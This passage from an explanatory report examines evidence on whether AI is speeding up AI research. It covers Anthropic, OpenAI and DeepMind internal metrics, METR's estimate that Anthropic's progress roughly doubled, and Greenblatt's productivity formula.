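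Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. In its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It chose Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

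Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the 51% result doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had caught up with the company's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative because all of them were tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The judge was itself a Claude model and may have rated suggestions that resembled its own more highly. Choosing a good next step within an investigation is also a smaller task than choosing a good question to investigate.

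Anthropic came closer to testing AI on a whole project in April 2026, when it gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

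METR's November update included research work without such a score. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at evaluation design, though. A year earlier, METR rated the best ones "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above" it. But experts have to do this grading, and the grades have no natural unit. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

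## What AI companies report about their own work and pace

Tests of AI working alone leave out most of what happens in an AI lab, such as meetings, vague problems and code that other people have to maintain. AI companies can observe all of this, and in 2026 they began to publish some of their records. Most of the published figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, but a few measure how fast the models improve.

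### How much code, and how useful

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. The 80% is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that software generated automatically.

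The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure productivity. Suppose a programmer used to write 500 lines a week. If Claude now writes 400 of them and the programmer writes 100, Claude's share is 80% but the output hasn't changed. If the programmer still writes 500 and Claude adds 2,000, Claude's share is also 80%, but the output is five times as large. The extra code may not be worth much, though. In 2025, a writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

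Anthropic's figures on volume are therefore more informative than the share. Code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which would make the claim stronger because output had already risen in 2025.) Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

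How much the rise in code overstates the rise in what engineers achieve depends on how code combines with other work. Kwa's inference that coding agents more than double what Anthropic's researchers achieve rests mainly on an assumption about this. Suppose that an engineer spends half the day coding and half on everything else, and that each new line of code needs a fixed amount of the other work. If coding became instant, the engineer could spend the whole day on the other work, but could still use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can partly substitute for other work or that much of the extra code isn't useful.

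Under the square-root formula from METR's example of documents and pull requests, producing 8 times as much code with the same amount of other work is worth √8, or about 2.8, times as much as before. If the extra code is less valuable, so that all the code together is only 3 times as useful as before, the gain is √3, or about 1.7 times. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept the assumptions or the conclusion. One comment on the argument describes a team that uses easily produced code to test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

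There is some evidence that the new code works. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections, and on the most open-ended tasks the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. But Claude does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The speed uplift on that job is very large, but the value uplift is much smaller if the company would never have spent four years on it.

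### Agent hours and human attention

OpenAI published comparable records in September 2026, which showed its researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments. It warned that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news account of the post, gives the numbers. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher was using over $600 of agent computation a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

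The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This could speed up research, but agents may not be the cause. As OpenAI acknowledges, its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI also found that little of the agents' output was high-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to stop a project.

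*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 6 to 1 by August. That is about twice OpenAI's 3.1 to 1, but Anthropic's figure counts interactive agents across the company, while OpenAI's covers only one part of the company, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic has automated twice as much. Agent hours also can't be converted to human hours at a fixed rate, since an agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend the hour on something useless.

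The employment study by Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This design is better than comparing company averages, because average output per person can rise just because a company hires better people or fewer beginners, and junior posts have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. The pattern held outside engineering, where sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. But adoption wasn't random. Employees may have taken up the tools when they had a lot of suitable work, and they were also gaining experience over the same period.

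Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is now the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now do "meta-work", building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do. Counts of code and agent hours leave out the time this takes. The demand on people's time also explains how output per person can rise a great deal while the number of agents rises much more.

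### Anthropic's index of research automation

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much AI carries out AI research itself, rather than assisting people with it. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes an index of this as one of three public measures, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. The index sorts research and development work into levels by how much people do and how much Claude does, up to work Claude does with full autonomy.

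Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of the work was fully autonomous. The gap between this figure and Claude's 80% share of merged code suggests that code share is a poor measure of who is in charge. An engineer can decide what to build, split it into parts and correct the result while Claude writes nearly every line.

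Claude also produced most of the ratings. A model rating work by its own model family could easily be too generous, or could misjudge how much a person contributed outside the written record. A constant bias would also affect the February figure, so it wouldn't explain most of the rise, but it could make the 26% figure wrong. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude led a quarter of the work at the same pace as people used to, the company would save labour, but its models wouldn't improve any faster.

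### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind has published the most direct denial of an acceleration. The first finding on research risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The second is that some components are "getting automated" but people remain involved.

The first finding relies on DeepMind's internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026. If that is right, progress sped up without a feedback loop. The index can't confirm the explanation, because extra computing power and better research both raise the score. To check it, outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model and how much improvement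 to expect from it.

For the second finding, DeepMind counted the pull requests that agents completed without a person steering or contributing, and their share rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. Although AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of the pull requests. If the autonomous pull requests were as much work as the others and took no human time, they would make this part of the job only 1/0.881 = 1.14 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger because AI also helps with the other 88%, but we can't tell from this count how much larger.

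AI could be contributing a lot even when an index rises steadily. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that an index rises 10 points a year but would have risen only 7 without AI. AI then accounts for 3 of the 10 points, even though the trend line is straight. DeepMind's finding would still be correct, but AI would matter more to the company than the finding suggests. An index can also lag, because research that went faster this summer raises the score only after the company has trained and tested a model that uses the results.

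In an interview published on November 29, 2026, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI could be behind many of the gains while their overall rate stays the same, and Kavukcuoglu may have had later models in mind. His remark is not a measurement and is weaker evidence than an index with several years of scores, but it does make it harder to assume that the October finding still describes the company.

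### Anthropic's index moves off its trend

In Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend in April 2026, but Opus 4.7 then returned to it. One explanation is that Mythos Preview was unusually large. Leaked information had placed it in a new tier of models larger than the Opus models. An unusually large model would score above the trend, and the next model of ordinary size would fall back towards it.

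In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued in part that even if AI had caused the change in slope, the cause would have been an earlier model rather than Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one. He considers this a minor or moderate flaw in the assessment.

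A combined trend can also speed up because the mix of companies in it changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it, which can happen even if neither company grows faster than before. A capability index that follows the best model from any company could speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

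By August, Anthropic was assessing whether its pace of progress had doubled, the threshold it had used for "dramatic acceleration". Its public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

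METR then made its own estimate of the pace during its 11 weeks at the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimated doubling is on top of an earlier speed-up across the whole field, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, because nearly all of METR's comparison period comes after that date.

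The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This means the past year brought roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

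When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is too high. The published evidence doesn't settle which is correct.

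METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, the obvious alternative explanation here as with Argon, did not cause the acceleration. Lorica recounts that the evaluators had data on Anthropic's training runs and ruled it out. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and readers can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic told METR that these were meant to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

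### Could the staff really be four times as productive?

The pace of Anthropic's model improvements is a rough check on its staff surveys. In April 2026, when Anthropic published its estimate that Mythos Preview made staff 4 times as productive, Greenblatt argued that if employees were that productive, the models should be improving much faster. Under Greenblatt's strict measure of productivity, a gain of 4 times means that the company would be equally happy to give up all AI help if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, 4 times as fast.

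Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives about 2.15 in this case. To get from there to overall progress, Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of the total to software research and one-third to larger training runs:

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Greenblatt thought a true gain of 4 times was very unlikely and guessed 1.55 times, which the same formula converts into progress about 1.18 times as fast. The results depend heavily on the weight of labour relative to computing power. Greenblatt uses 0.55 and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table gives the pace of overall progress for each weight.

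| Weight on labour | Staff 1.55 times as fast | Staff 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| 0.70 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

Greenblatt argued that a real fourfold gain would be alarming, so Anthropic should explain what it meant by the figure, but did not claim that a slow trend had disproved the survey. If Greenblatt came to believe the figure, the median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from about four years away to 1.3 years, mostly because current models would be more capable than they had seemed.

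A commenter on Redwood Research's blog agreed that Anthropic had a lot to clarify and suggested that Greenblatt write the survey that the companies should use. The commenter also rejected two common measures, the time that current tasks would take without AI and the share of work that AI does, because neither accounts for how having AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

Anthropic partly answered the request in its June essay. The survey had asked about output on the kinds of project people would have worked on regardless, which excludes some of the low-value work that AI makes easy. Anthropic also wrote that it expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than 4 times. In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of an earlier Anthropic report, which used a staff survey to argue that risks from automated research were low. METR found that the survey was too small and too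 loosely worded to support this conclusion, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

Greenblatt's formula can be run in reverse on METR's autumn estimate to find how much faster staff would have to work. If progress is 2 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, which would require staff to work about 4.2 times as fast as in the comparison period. That is close to the survey figure Greenblatt found so hard to believe, though it describes a company with newer models than the company in the survey had. The required staff speed would be about 1.7 times as fast if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and about 9 times as fast if progress is 3 times as fast.
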